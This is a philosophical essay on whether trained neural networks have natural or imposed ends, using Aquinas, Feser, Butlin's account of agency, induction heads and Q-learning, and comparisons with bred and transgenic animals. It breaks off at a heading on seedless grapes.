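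Deployment functions are imposed ends, because they change when users change their minds. If the bank starts using the same network to sort its post, the functions of the network's parts may change even though the parts stay the same. But users can also give purposes to things that have natural ends, as a rider does with a horse.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, leave open whose purposes determine an AI system's functions. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants' credit. Its designers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. If the meaning of its internal states depends on their functions, those functions might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever promotes the system's own survival or the nearest equivalent, or from the goals of the people and the system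 taken together. Cappelen and Dever don't argue for any of these options, but they suggest judging them by how much knowledge each would help the system's interpreters gain.

To explain the survival option, they compare AI systems to wasps that people train to find explosives. The trainers lace TNT with sugar, and the wasps learn to fly toward the smell of TNT to get food. The wasps therefore have an end of their own in doing what their trainers want. The strong version of the transmission principle would rule this out if it applied to training an animal. A defender of the principle can reply that the wasps had a nature before anyone trained them, while a network starts as random numbers.

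It is also hard to say what survival would be for a network, since it doesn't need food to persist. The nearest equivalent may be that people keep using it, in which case it survives by being useful to them. Its own ends and its designers' would then be hard to tell apart.

### What an induction head is for

Induction heads are a useful test because researchers understand fairly well what they do. Language models contain many attention heads, which let the processing of one word draw on earlier words. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already appeared. Suppose a story mentions Captain Okafor, and "Captain" appears again a page later. The head finds the earlier "Captain", picks up the word that followed it, and makes "Okafor" more probable as the next word.

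In the simplest version, two heads do this together. A head in an early layer adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Okafor" is marked as coming after "Captain". When the model reaches the second "Captain", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a word marked this way and copies that word into the prediction. This arrangement emerges while the model learns to predict the next word.

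A simplified calculation shows why training would favour it. The usual loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the head raises the probability of "Okafor" from 0.01 to 0.6, and the probabilities of all other words shrink in proportion. "Reyes", which also had a probability of 0.01, falls to about 0.004.

| Next word in the text | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
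|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 4.61 | 0.51 |
| Reyes | 4.61 | 5.51 |

Copying lowers the loss by about 4.1 when the pattern repeats and raises it by about 0.9 when it doesn't, so the head lowers the average loss if the pattern repeats more than about 18 per cent of the time. Names and phrases in ordinary text repeat often, so training moves the weights towards copying.

Training kept the induction head because its copying lowered the loss, so a selected-effects account could call either copying or lowering the loss its function. "Copying" is the more informative answer because it distinguishes the induction head from the part that tracks singular and plural. Everything that training keeps for its effects lowers the loss, just as every useful organ helps an animal survive.

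The choice of function matters when the text reads "Captain Reyes". If the head's function is copying, it has worked properly and the prediction has gone wrong for another reason, but if its function is lowering the loss, it has failed. Neither verdict is absurd. Millikan points out that a mating display still has the function of attracting a mate even when no mate comes.

Serving the company is a different kind of candidate for the head's function, because the company's profits aren't in the loss. The same head would have formed if the company had gone bankrupt during training, as long as the computers kept running. But the company's aims do explain why that loss was used, and whether this gives the head a further function depends on the theory of function.

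| Account | Function of an induction head |
|---|---|
| Garson | Copying, if a network's parameters count as a population |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Its contribution to lowering the loss, which it makes by copying |
| Millikan | Improving predictions, derived from the engineers' purpose; perhaps also copying, once people reproduce the network because it works |
| Deployment functions | Copying, where this helps with what people now use the network for |
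| Cappelen and Dever | Undecided between the designers' purpose, the system's and a joint one |

Serving the company can be a derived function, in Millikan's sense, if the engineers wanted good predictions in order to make money, and a deployment function if the company runs the model for profit. Neither theory implies that serving the company replaces copying. The loss may also reward effects that the engineers never wanted, and a part can then have a selected function that serves nobody's aim.

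### From the functions of parts to the goals of a whole

Even if an induction head has the function of copying, the network as a whole may have no ends. Butlin notes that a heart has a function but is not an agent. Hylomorphists would still need to know whether the whole network is directed at anything.

Butlin asks when a whole system has goals, starting from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske. For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought controls, and it requires learning. Suppose that a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. Some state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of that correlation. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it doesn't act in Dretske's sense because it hasn't learned to respond.

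Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it occurs with pictures of pandas, and training linked that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets the conditions, but Butlin doesn't think it pursues anything. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer for each input and its own answers don't affect what comes next.

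In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of correct answers, outputs also affect later inputs. In a method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate some way towards correcting this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that usually makes later rewards count for less.

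Suppose a robot can pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the game, or open a door, which gives no reward but leads to a prize worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. The first time the robot opens the door, its estimate for doing so stays at 0. It then takes the prize, and its estimate for taking the prize rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the robot comes to prefer opening the door because it leads to the prize, even though opening it gives no reward.

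Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it learns to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole sequence of interaction. The robot meets this condition, but AlexNet doesn't. He says that such a system has a goal, which belongs to the whole system because the whole system interacts with its surroundings over the sequence. Each of its parts can have a function without having a goal.

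By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't change the text it sees next. It can contain many induction heads and still have no goal. Reinforcement learning can change this, but in the simplest case, where the model receives one reward for a complete response, whether it is an agent depends on what counts as an output. If the whole response is one output, there is no later input for it to affect, and Butlin denies that learning of this kind is enough for agency. But if each word is a separate output, the model may qualify, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. The case for agency is clearer when the model learns by using tools over many steps, because what it does to a file affects what it reads later.

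A defender of the transmission principle can accept all this and still say that the robot's goal is an imposed end, because somebody decided that the prize was worth 10. Butlin explains when a system has a goal but leaves open whether that goal is natural or imposed. His definition requires the learning process to have the function of promoting reward, and in a machine that function comes from designers. Having a goal also doesn't show that the system has a good of its own, because getting more reward need not benefit the robot.

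Butlin's account also makes goals depend on the past. He concludes that a network trained by supervised learning to imitate everything a reinforcement learner does isn't an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to what its outputs make possible. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by accident, would not at first be an agent. Two things could then have the same present organisation while only one had goals. Anyone who thinks that a thing's ends follow from its form will find this hard to accept.

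## The view that form decides, and not who made the thing

Hylomorphists think a thing's ends follow from its form, so they give less weight to its history. Feser (2014), in *Welcome to the machine*, writes that whether something came about through human interference is "a secondary issue". He counts dog breeds created by people and water synthesised in laboratories as natural in Aristotle's sense, because both have substantial forms. A random pile of stones at the bottom of a hill has only an accidental form, even though nobody piled them up.

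Feser thinks people confuse the two distinctions because they usually coincide. Most things with merely accidental forms are man-made, and most things that occur without human help have substantial forms. So being man-made is a clue that a thing lacks a substantial form, not the reason it lacks one. He thinks even plastic and Styrofoam plausibly have substantial forms, because they have causal powers that don't reduce to those of their ingredients. A plastic cup is then like a wooden bed, a natural material in an imposed shape.

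### Four cases

Whether anyone selected or arranged a thing is one question, and whether it has a substantial form is another. Crossing them gives four cases.

| | Has a substantial form | Has only an accidental form |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody selected or arranged it | Wild wolf | Heap of stones, or vines that grew into a hammock shape by chance |
| People selected or arranged it | Bred dog | Hammock that Tarzan tied |

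The wolf and the dog both have natural ends, such as digesting food and raising young. The heap and the hammocks have none, although the stones and vines in them do. Whether a thing has natural ends therefore depends on its column. The bottom row adds human involvement, which gives the hammock an imposed end but doesn't give it natural ends or take them away from the dog.

The table only lists Feser's verdicts, and someone who doesn't believe in substantial forms has no reason to accept them. But they are awkward for a hylomorphist who holds the strong version of the transmission principle. Breeders choose a selection criterion, so that version implies that a bred dog has only imposed ends, while a wolf that digests its food in the same way does not.

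A trained network belongs in the bottom row, because engineers choose the loss and the training data. Its column is disputed. Tabaczek, who thinks AI systems are sophisticated aggregates, would put it in the right column. *Fondement hylémorphique de la discontinuité métaphysique entre l’intelligence artificielle et la subjectivité*, a study in legal philosophy, implies the same placement, since it argues that artificial systems lack substantial unity.

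Philosophers have usually denied that artefacts are natural substances because artefacts lack the autonomy of living things. Cooper (2025) argues in *Examining Aristotle's Substance* that advances in AI could justify revising the distinction between artefacts and natural substances. A Thomist can reply that running without help isn't enough to make a machine a natural substance, since a wound clock also runs without help.

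The European Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture* allows that people could make an AI system into a substance if the system's structure came from the natural processes of its parts, with some added force such as heat, as when dough becomes bread. It suggests organic or quantum computers as possible cases. A machine without this kind of unity could not be a substance, at least for a Thomist.

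Part of the disagreement is about how to tell substances from artifacts. The philosopher Eleonore Stump proposes that a substance has properties and powers that are not simply the sum of those its constituents have outside the whole. Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, object that this criterion is too broad. A compass or a computer can do things that its parts can't do individually, and they don't think Aquinas would have called either a substance.

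A trained network would probably pass Stump's test too, since a single parameter outside the network doesn't predict anything. But if an astrolabe also passes, then passing is weak evidence that the network resembles a dog. Feser's version is stricter, because the powers of the whole must not reduce to those of the parts, even when the parts are working together. It is much harder to settle whether a network's powers reduce in this way than who chose its loss function.

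### The archer and the shipbuilder

Aquinas also has to separate a thing's form from its origin, because he thinks every natural thing has a maker. In his Fifth Way, the last of his five arguments for the existence of God, he observes that things without intelligence regularly act in ways that lead to good results. He argues that they can't aim at an end unless something intelligent directs them, as an archer directs an arrow, and concludes that an intelligent being directs all natural things.

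Taken alone, this comparison suggests that natural things have only imposed ends. An arrow has no tendency of its own to fly towards a target. If an acorn is like an arrow, becoming an oak would be God's purpose and not the acorn's own end.

Aquinas argues against this conclusion in *The Governance of Things in General*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. He considers the objection that things whose behaviour follows necessarily from what they are don't need an outside governor. He replies that this necessity itself comes from God, as an arrow's course comes from the archer. But he adds that God gives a creature its nature, while what people impress on natural things beyond their natures "involves violence".

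Violence here means movement that an outside force produces against or apart from a thing's own tendencies. Without the archer, the arrow would fall to the ground. God doesn't have to force an acorn to become an oak, because God gave it the tendency to become one.

Aquinas's remark about violence covers only what people add to natural things beyond their natures, so it gives the transmission principle less support than it might seem to. The remark applies to the archer and to Tarzan tying his vines, but it doesn't obviously apply to a breeder, because people didn't add digestion to the nature of a dog.

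Aquinas also says, in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, that the target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's motion. So whoever chooses or directs a thing can share an end with it. This fits the weak version of the transmission principle, which allows other ends.

A second comparison shows more clearly how an end can come from a maker and still be natural. It appears in *The Principles of Natural Science*, the part of Aquinas's commentary on the *Physics* on nature and its causes. Some people denied that nature acts for ends because it doesn't deliberate. Aristotle answers that skilled craftsmen don't deliberate either, and Aquinas gives the example of a writer who forms letters without thinking about how.

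Aquinas concludes that nature seems to differ from art only in being inside the thing it shapes. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, a ship would form by nature. He describes nature as an art that God has put into things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to "move themselves to take the form of a ship".

Aquinas explains nature by imagining a shipbuilder who gives timbers the power to form a ship by themselves. In an ordinary shipyard, the plan stays in the builder's mind and the timbers stay where the workers put them. Both builders want a ship, but the imaginary builder's timbers form one through a tendency of their own, even though they have it only because he gave it to them. If a chooser's purpose always made the resulting ends imposed, this difference wouldn't matter, but Aquinas's explanation depends on it.

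The same commentary makes a similar point about falling bodies. Aquinas says that a heavy body falls because of its form, but that its mover is whatever generated the body and gave it that form. The fall is still natural, even though the form came from something else.

Aquinas imagines timbers that can move themselves because of what they have become. A trained network resembles them in that it goes on working after the engineers have stopped adjusting it, but its abilities might instead be like a clock's, which depend on an arrangement of parts that already have natures of their own. The shipbuilder comparison removes the objection that a power can't be natural if someone gave it to the thing for a purpose, but it doesn't settle whether a network is more like the timbers or the clock.

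### Where an end comes from and what it consists in

The origin of a thing's end is whatever caused the thing to have it, and the ground is what having that end consists in now. The phrase "because a maker gave it that purpose" can refer to either, which makes the transmission principle look more plausible than it is. An acorn's end originates in God, according to Aquinas, but its ground is the acorn's form. For a hammock's end, both the origin and the ground lie in what people intend.

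In *Design and Teleology*, Koons grounds natural ends in a substance's powers. By his definition, a substance is supposed to produce an effect E in circumstances C if and only if its nature includes a power to produce E in C. Electrons, for example, have a power to repel other electrons. The definition doesn't depend on how the substance came to have its nature. A dishwasher's purpose, by contrast, depends on what its designers and users intend.

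Koons accepts that a thing could have a purpose of its own without a designer, since the idea involves no contradiction. He treats the Fifth Way as an inference to the best explanation. So many unintelligent things have such regular powers that he thinks a creator best explains how they got them. On this view, a designer may explain why there are natural ends, but isn't part of what a natural end is.

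Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, finds the same structure in Aquinas's account of providence. Aquinas holds that natures work towards their ends through principles inside them, but also that things without knowledge need direction from outside. According to Barnes, Aquinas reconciles these claims by saying that God directs things through their inner principles. Feser (2009) similarly contrasts Aquinas with the Platonic view that a divine mind imposes purposes on nature from outside.

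Other Thomists think Feser makes too much of this contrast when he explains the Fifth Way. George (2010), in *An Aristotelian-Thomist Responds to Edward Feser's "Teleology"*, argues that the proof depends on things being directed to ends, whether or not the direction is intrinsic. *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley's Argument from Design* (2015) also denies that Feser's view of teleology bears on the proof. But this dispute is about how to argue for God's existence. George accepts that natural things are inherently ordered to ends, so her criticism doesn't undermine the distinction between origin and ground.

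The distinction also explains one objection that Koons, drawing on work with Alexander Pruss, makes to Millikan's theory of functions. Suppose a distant ancestor of ours, Sim, has a mutation that produces the first neural structures for consciousness. On Millikan's theory, a new structure can't have a function until it has helped earlier bearers to survive. If consciousness requires the structures to have their function, Sim isn't conscious but Sim's children are, even though their brains work the same way.

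Koons finds this implausible because he thinks an animal's powers matter, not its place in a line of descent. Defenders of Millikan could reply that her theory is about functions, and that consciousness needn't depend on them. But to be consistent, a hylomorphist who shares Koons's view of ends has to apply it to machines too.

Two networks could have identical parameters and run on identical computers, even if engineers trained one and a random number generator produced the other's parameters by a very unlikely accident. Given any text, the two would make the same predictions by the same steps. If ends follow from form, either both networks have natural ends or neither does. Only one was trained with a chosen loss, so on this view the loss can't determine whether a network's ends are natural.

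### Whether a maker's contribution weakens a thing's unity

Marmodoro and Page give origin more importance in their reading of Aquinas. They quote his commentary on the *Metaphysics*, where he says that genuine substances are natural in their being and also come into being by natural means. On their reading, a thing must end up with the right form, and that form must also have the right role in producing it.

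Marmodoro and Page explain this role by looking at a thing's parts. A smith who makes a saw chooses iron because the teeth must be hard, but the form of the saw doesn't make the iron hard. On Aquinas's account of reproduction, a form from a cat's father turns matter from its mother into flesh. The growing cat then turns its food into more flesh, blood and bone. Marmodoro and Page say that a substantial form "descends" into the parts, meaning that it is responsible for each part's existence and for what kind of thing it is.

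When an artisan helps to make a thing, its form is no longer solely responsible for what it is. Marmodoro and Page conclude that the artisan's contribution compromises the thing's unity. If they are right, human involvement can affect which column a thing belongs in, so the bottom row of the table isn't as harmless as Feser thinks.

Marmodoro and Page treat bread as an intermediate case, which they call a deficient substance. Aquinas says that mixing flour with water and heating the mixture can produce a substantial form. Every part of the bread is bread, so the form is present throughout. Bread is deficient because the baker and the oven, rather than the form of bread, brought this about. Marmodoro and Page say something similar about the frogs and snakes that Aquinas thought magicians could produce by art, since every bit of such a frog is frog but its form didn't generate it.

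So even on this reading, an artisan's contribution doesn't always prevent a thing from having a substantial form. The artisan's purpose doesn't seem to prevent this either. Suppose a fire in a damp mill happened to bake some wet flour. Nobody meant to make bread, but the form of bread still didn't produce the loaf. If that is what makes ordinary bread deficient, the accidental loaf is deficient too. The account is about what caused the parts to be as they are, whether or not anyone intended it.

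Water is harder to fit in because it doesn't reproduce or feed, so its form doesn't produce its parts the way a cat's does. If a chemist's help made laboratory water deficient, a glass of it would differ in unity from a glass of rainwater with the same powers. Feser's verdict that laboratory water simply has a substantial form is more natural.

Marmodoro and Page also object that Feser's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic ends can't classify the magicians' frogs, because it is unclear whether the frogs' tendencies belong to them or come from the magicians who use them. But Feser's remark about dog breeds suggests an answer. If a magician's frog catches flies because it is a frog, catching flies is a natural end, however the frog came about. The magician can also use the frog to impress an audience, which gives it an imposed end.

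A breeder contributes much less than a baker, who mixes and heats the ingredients of the loaf. The breeder decides which dogs mate, and the puppy then grows inside its mother, using nourishment to build its own bones and muscles. Choosing the parents affects which puppies exist and, over many generations, what the breed is like. But each puppy's form plays the same role in producing its parts as a wolf cub's form does. By Marmodoro and Page's standard, then, a bred dog should count as a full substance.

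Genetic engineering is a harder case, because the engineer changes an organism's material directly. A reader commenting on Feser's essay mentions *E. coli* bacteria modified to produce insulin. Unlike Tarzan's vines, they don't need anyone to keep them in order. Another reader replies that the bacteria are still *E. coli*, with a new feature. This seems right, since the descendants of the first modified cell make their own parts, including the parts that produce insulin. Making insulin for people may be an imposed end, but the bacteria still have natural ends such as feeding and dividing.

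Training resembles baking more than breeding in this respect. The training procedure changes the network's parameters from outside, and the network doesn't make the chips that store them. By Marmodoro and Page's standard, this counts strongly against the network being a full substance. At best it would be like bread, and it may be no more unified than a saw. But this argument depends on how the network gets its parts, not on anyone's purpose in choosing the loss function, so it would work equally well if the engineers had chosen the function at random.

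### Whether only God can give a thing a nature

A defender of the transmission principle can reply that only God can confer a nature, so whatever an engineer makes can have only imposed ends.

This reply needs the contrast between human and divine making that Gaine draws in *God is an Artificer*. Feser claims that God doesn't relate to natural things as an artificer relates to artefacts. Gaine responds that Aquinas calls natural things, in a way, God's artefacts. But a human maker gives existing material an accidental form, while God can give a thing its substantial form, its intrinsic ends and its whole existence.

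The disagreement is partly about the word "artefact". In *Nature versus art*, Feser accepts that God designs natural things according to patterns in the divine mind, but he refuses to call them artefacts because he thinks an artefact, by definition, consists of natural things that already exist. Gaine uses the word without this implication when the maker is God. On his usage, calling something an artefact isn't enough to show that its ends are imposed. One must also show that its maker could give it only an accidental form. Flynn and Fourie leave out this step when they begin by classifying AI systems as artefacts.

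Dogs are a good test of the claim that only God can confer a nature. Someone could argue from this claim that bred dogs have no natures, because breeders aren't God. That conclusion is false by Feser's standards, so the argument must be flawed.

A defender can reply that breeders don't need to confer the dog's nature, because puppies get it from their parents and, a Thomist will add, ultimately from God. This reply weakens the argument about machines. If a bred dog can have a nature that its breeder didn't confer, the defender must show not only that engineers can't confer one on a network, but also that nothing else involved in making or training the network could supply it. A breeder starts with living parents, but a new substance doesn't always need them, as water made in a laboratory shows.

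Aquinas explains how people can be involved in such cases. In a passage that Marmodoro and Page quote, he says that art can't introduce a substantial form by itself, but it can do so by using the power of nature as an instrument. A chemist who makes water brings hydrogen and oxygen together and supplies a spark. The chemist chose the result, but the powers of the gases produce the water. To apply this to a network, we have to ask whether the natural powers of its materials produce a new form when engineers build and train it.

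There is a strong reason to say no. The European Conservative explains that hydrogen and oxygen lose their own substantial forms when they become water, and that a house would be a substance only if its wood, stone and metal did the same. When a reader asks how God could make a man from dust, Feser answers that matter that had the form of dust would take on the form of a man, rather than God engineering the dust into a man.

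Nothing like this seems to happen in an ordinary computer. Training changes the electrical states that store the parameters, but the silicon and copper remain silicon and copper. Aquinas also says making an artefact isn't natural because the material has no natural potential for the artefact's form. Silicon doesn't obviously tend towards predicting English. Someone who thinks a network has a substantial form would have to explain why these materials are less complete in themselves than they appear, or reject Aquinas's account of how substances form.

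### The argument without the transmission principle

This reason leads to an argument against natural ends in machines that does not appeal to the engineers' purpose. It relies on a rule of Aquinas's, which Marmodoro and Page quote, that anything a thing acquires after its being is complete is accidental to it.

1. The silicon and metals in a computer are complete substances before training begins.
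2. Whatever complete substances acquire, while remaining what they are, is an accidental form.
3. During training they remain what they are and acquire only a new arrangement of physical states.
4. So the trained network has only an accidental form.
5. A thing with only an accidental form has no natural ends of its own.

On this view, the network has no natural ends as a network, although its silicon and copper do. A critic can ask whether the network is just an arrangement of hardware, or whether a substance can have other substances as parts. Neither question is about who chose the loss, and the argument also applies to the network whose parameters came from a random number generator.

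The numbered argument that began with the engineers' choice of loss reaches nearly the same conclusion on weaker grounds. If a trained network has no substantial form, it has no natural ends for the transmission principle to exclude. If it has one, it belongs in the same cell of the table as the bred dog, and the engineers' choice wouldn't take away its natural ends. The choice of loss therefore adds nothing to the argument against natural ends.

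The designer's choice may still explain why a trained network has imposed ends when its accidental twin has none until somebody uses it. Tarzan's hammock differs in the same way from the one that formed by chance. This is enough to support the weak version of the transmission principle. To defend the strong version, someone would have to return to the example of the bred dog and argue that its ends are really the breeder's.

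## Whether domesticated organisms have ends of their own or their breeders'

Some environmental philosophers have argued for something close to this while writing about conservation and biotechnology, with no interest in defending Thomism. If they are right, hylomorphists such as Feser, who counts dog breeds as natural things, were wrong to attribute natural ends to bred animals, and the bred dog is no longer a counterexample to the transmission principle.

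### Callicott's living artefacts

In 1980 the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in *Animal Liberation*, called domestic animals "living artifacts". He was defending the land ethic of the conservationist Aldo Leopold, which judges actions by how they affect the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals. From that point of view, he thought, a herd of cattle is at least as much of a blight on the landscape as a fleet of off-road vehicles. He also thought that animal liberationists were confused when they complained that factory farms frustrate the natural behaviour of chickens and calves. His reasoning has three steps:

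1. People created domestic animals, so these animals are artefacts.
2. Artefacts have no natural behaviour.
3. So talking about a chicken's natural behaviour makes hardly more sense than talking about a chair's.

Callicott leaves the second step unstated, and it works only if "artefact" changes its meaning. In the first step, an artefact is anything people brought about. In the second, it has to be something like a chair, whose wood has no tendency to be a chair. A chicken may be an artefact in the first sense, but we need a separate reason to think it is like a chair in this respect.

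Callicott's best argument is that livestock depend on people. He says enslaved people and caged cheetahs could live without their captors, so the captors have to hold them by constant force. But people have bred cows, pigs, sheep and chickens to be docile, stupid and dependent. If everyone released their livestock, most would starve or freeze in winter, and some breeds might be unable to reproduce without help.

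That may show that release would be bad for livestock, but it doesn't show that they have no ends. A tapeworm can't live outside a host, yet its feeding serves the tapeworm, not the host. Callicott himself imagines released cattle and sheep waiting around farm buildings for food and shelter, which abandoned chairs would not do.

The comparison with furniture also fits badly with the essay's objection to factory farming. KBJ (2009), a blogger on animal ethics, quotes Callicott as saying that factory farming is immoral because it turns organic processes into mechanical ones. If a hen were already like a chair, it would have no organic processes for a farm to mechanize.

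In *'Back Together Again' Again*, Callicott (1998) calls his earlier essay infamous and repudiates many of its conclusions, although he still accepts a less sharp version of its distinction between animal liberation and environmental ethics. He also describes the view of Paul Taylor, Holmes Rolston and Lawrence Johnson that every organism has a telos, an end that it strives for even if unconsciously, so that its life can go better or worse. He doesn't adopt their approach to ethics, but his main objection, that it can't account for the value of species and ecosystems, gives no reason to deny that a cow has ends.

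In a later forum comment, Callicott writes that industrial farming betrays an implicit contract between people and domestic animals. He thinks protection from predators, hunger and bad weather, followed by a quick and painless death, might not be such a bad deal. This view is very different from his earlier comparison of domestic animals to tables and chairs, because a deal can be good or bad for an animal only if the animal has a good of its own.

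### Lee's biotic artefacts

In *Patenting and Transgenic Organisms*, the philosopher Keekok Lee (2003) makes a more careful argument that doesn't depend on comparing animals with furniture. She asks whether organisms that carry DNA from another species are inventions. She calls them biotic (living) artefacts, and thinks that being an artefact comes in degrees. A tomato plant with a flounder gene is more of an artefact than a hybrid from ordinary crossbreeding, because neither evolution nor traditional breeding could have produced it. Breeders who make ordinary hybrids combine varieties of the same species and stay fairly close to what evolution does.

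Her main example is a cow with a human DNA sequence that makes her produce a human protein in her milk. Lee argues roughly as follows:

1. The cow still eats, digests and mates as other cows do. These mechanisms make her an organism of a certain kind.
2. They don't make her the transgenic organism that she now is. The foreign DNA does that.
3. Because of the foreign DNA, some of her mechanisms serve a human purpose and not their normal end, which is to produce milk with the proteins of her own kind.
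4. So she appears to be carrying out her own telos, but the appearance is misleading.

Lee says that the foreign DNA has "hijacked" these mechanisms. The word fits the cow's milk production fairly well, but it implies that she had ends of her own for people to displace. The argument also covers only some of her mechanisms, and gives no reason to think that the purpose of her digestion is to serve a drug company.

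The second step is doubtful too. Lee identifies the cow by its new DNA and then treats that DNA as the cow's essence. But we could also identify a cow by its ear tag, which isn't part of its essence. Lee would answer, correctly, that DNA affects an animal much more deeply than a tag does. Even so, a deeply altered cow might still be a cow, just as the bacteria altered to produce insulin are still *E. coli*. *Patenting and Transgenic Organisms: A Reply to Lee* concedes that her conclusion is hard to contest within her framework, which contrasts the results of natural evolution with those of technology. But this contrast concerns only origins, and an animal's origin may not determine its ends.

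Lee's *Living Organisms* (2005) also applies the term "biotic artefacts" to the products of ordinary domestication, but her argument about hijacking is much weaker for these organisms. An ordinary dairy cow makes more milk than her ancestors did, though it is still cow's milk. By Lee's own standard, breeders have displaced less of this cow's end than genetic engineers could.

Lee (2005), in *Zoos*, extends the term to zoo animals, because keepers feed, house and medicate them so thoroughly that natural selection stops operating. She also distinguishes between animals existing "by themselves" and existing "for themselves". This distinction is useful for farm animals, whether or not she is right about zoos. A dairy cow doesn't exist by herself in the sense of living without human help, but she may still exist for herself if that means her activities sustain her own life.

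Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, holds that artefacts always result from human intention and have functions, while natural entities are independent of human purposes and have no functions. A bred cow fits neither description well. Breeders' intentions help to explain how much milk she gives, but nobody intended the function of her stomach, which is the same as that of a wild ox's.

Siipi (2003), in *Artefacts and Living Artefacts*, proposes two conditions for being an artefact. People must intentionally bring the thing into existence by giving it certain properties, and doing so must give it functions that its raw materials lacked. A carpenter makes a chair by shaping it. Parents may intend to have a baby and later teach it to speak, but having the baby and shaping it are separate activities, so the baby isn't an artefact.

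A pedigree puppy falls somewhere between the chair and the baby, because the breeder influences what it will be like only by picking its parents. Siipi's conditions for being an artefact concern how a thing came about and whether it gained new functions. A puppy could meet both and still have ends of its own.

### Rollin and a telos that breeding can change

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin, who wrote about animal welfare, borrowed the word "telos" from Aristotle to name the needs and interests that make up an animal's nature. He thought farm animals plainly have a telos. People couldn't have domesticated animals without understanding the basics of their telos, and domestication then changed it by making the animals more docile.

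In *On Telos and Genetic Engineering* (1998), Rollin argued that we should respect an animal's telos, but that respecting it doesn't require leaving it unchanged. Hens engineered to have no urge to build nests, for example, would suffer less in cages, although he would rather have changed the cages. He also proposed that genetic engineers shouldn't make animals worse off than their parent stock.

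Rollin's view is almost the reverse of Callicott's early one. He holds that a breeder's purpose can explain why an animal has a certain telos, but that the telos belongs to the animal, so people can wrong it by ignoring its telos. A Thomist might object that breeding changes features such as a cow's temperament but not her nature, though on both views the cow's needs are her own.

Donovan (2018), in *"Subjects-of-a-Life," Entelechy, and Intrinsic Teleology*, also returns to ancient ideas of form and purpose, without their theology. She argues that every creature has an inherited formal identity that it strives to sustain, and she uses this to condemn transgenic engineering. Describing this identity as inherited supports the view that ordinary bred animals have ends of their own, because a puppy inherits its form from its parents and not from the breeder who paired them.

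Struik, Bos and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Tensions between Natural and Utility Purpose of Farm Animals*, argue that a farm animal or crop plant can have a telos from its own nature and a second one that people impose because it is useful to them, without the second replacing the first. They discuss tensions between the two and note that many of these organisms can no longer survive without people.

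### Aristotle on tame animals

Aristotle sounds less favourable to this view in the first book of the *Politics*. He says that plants exist for the sake of animals, and animals for the sake of people. He thinks tame animals exist for work and food, and most wild ones for food, clothing and tools, because nature makes nothing without a purpose.

This passage gives little support to the idea that bred animals are a special case, because Aristotle says much the same in it about wild deer as about cows. If he meant that cows have only our ends, the same would be true of deer, and hardly any animal would have a natural end. He also says that tame animals have a better nature than wild ones, and are better off under human rule because it keeps them safe. He says this while defending slavery, so it deserves some suspicion, but he is assuming that a cow has a good of her own, which people can serve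 well or badly.

Elsewhere, Aristotle says that "for the sake of" can refer either to an aim or to a beneficiary. Medicine, for example, aims at health and benefits the patient. If people are only the beneficiaries of animals, then a calf's growth can still aim at becoming an adult cow. Whether he meant this in the *Politics* is a matter of interpretation.

Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, argues that many recent scholars have distinguished too sharply between intrinsic and extrinsic ends. They rightly reject the idea that the main function of animals is to serve people, but some of them infer that an animal acts only to realise its own nature. Lauzon thinks Aristotle allows intermediate cases, and that self-realisation is the central case of a natural end but not the only one.

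Lauzon also finds that scholars call Aristotle's teleology intrinsic for four different reasons:

- The good that a thing aims at is not in some separate realm.
- Reaching its end is valuable in itself, not just useful to something else.
- The thing itself benefits.
- The cause of the movement is inside the thing.

A wild animal usually benefits from the processes inside its own body, but breeding can change who benefits. When a dairy cow goes on giving milk long after the farmer has taken her calf away, her body makes the milk but the farmer benefits. Her milk production is intrinsic in the sense that her own body carries it out, but not in the sense that it benefits her. There may therefore be no single answer to whether its end is natural or imposed.

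### Darwin on whose good selection serves

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished breeding from natural selection by who benefits. He wrote that man selects "only for his own good", while nature selects for the good of the being itself. One of his examples is the short-beaked tumbler pigeon. Fanciers highly prized short beaks, but among the best birds more chicks died in the egg than got out, so the fanciers had to help them hatch.

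Darwin was right that the fanciers selected the short beak for their own pleasure, but it doesn't follow that everything the pigeon does is for them. The chick tries to hatch, and the short beak makes that harder. We couldn't call this bad for the chick if its only end were to please its owner.

Darwin's description of natural selection is too generous, because selection favours traits that leave more descendants, even if they harm the individual. Pacific salmon, for instance, die after they spawn. If natural ends had to come from a process that always favoured the individual's good, even wild organisms would have fewer such ends than hylomorphists think.

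Darwin also wrote that his theory would collapse if anyone could prove that some part of one species had formed exclusively for the good of another. He meant parts that arise by natural selection. Breeders do seem able to produce features that benefit only another species, and seedless grapes look like an example.

### The seedless grape

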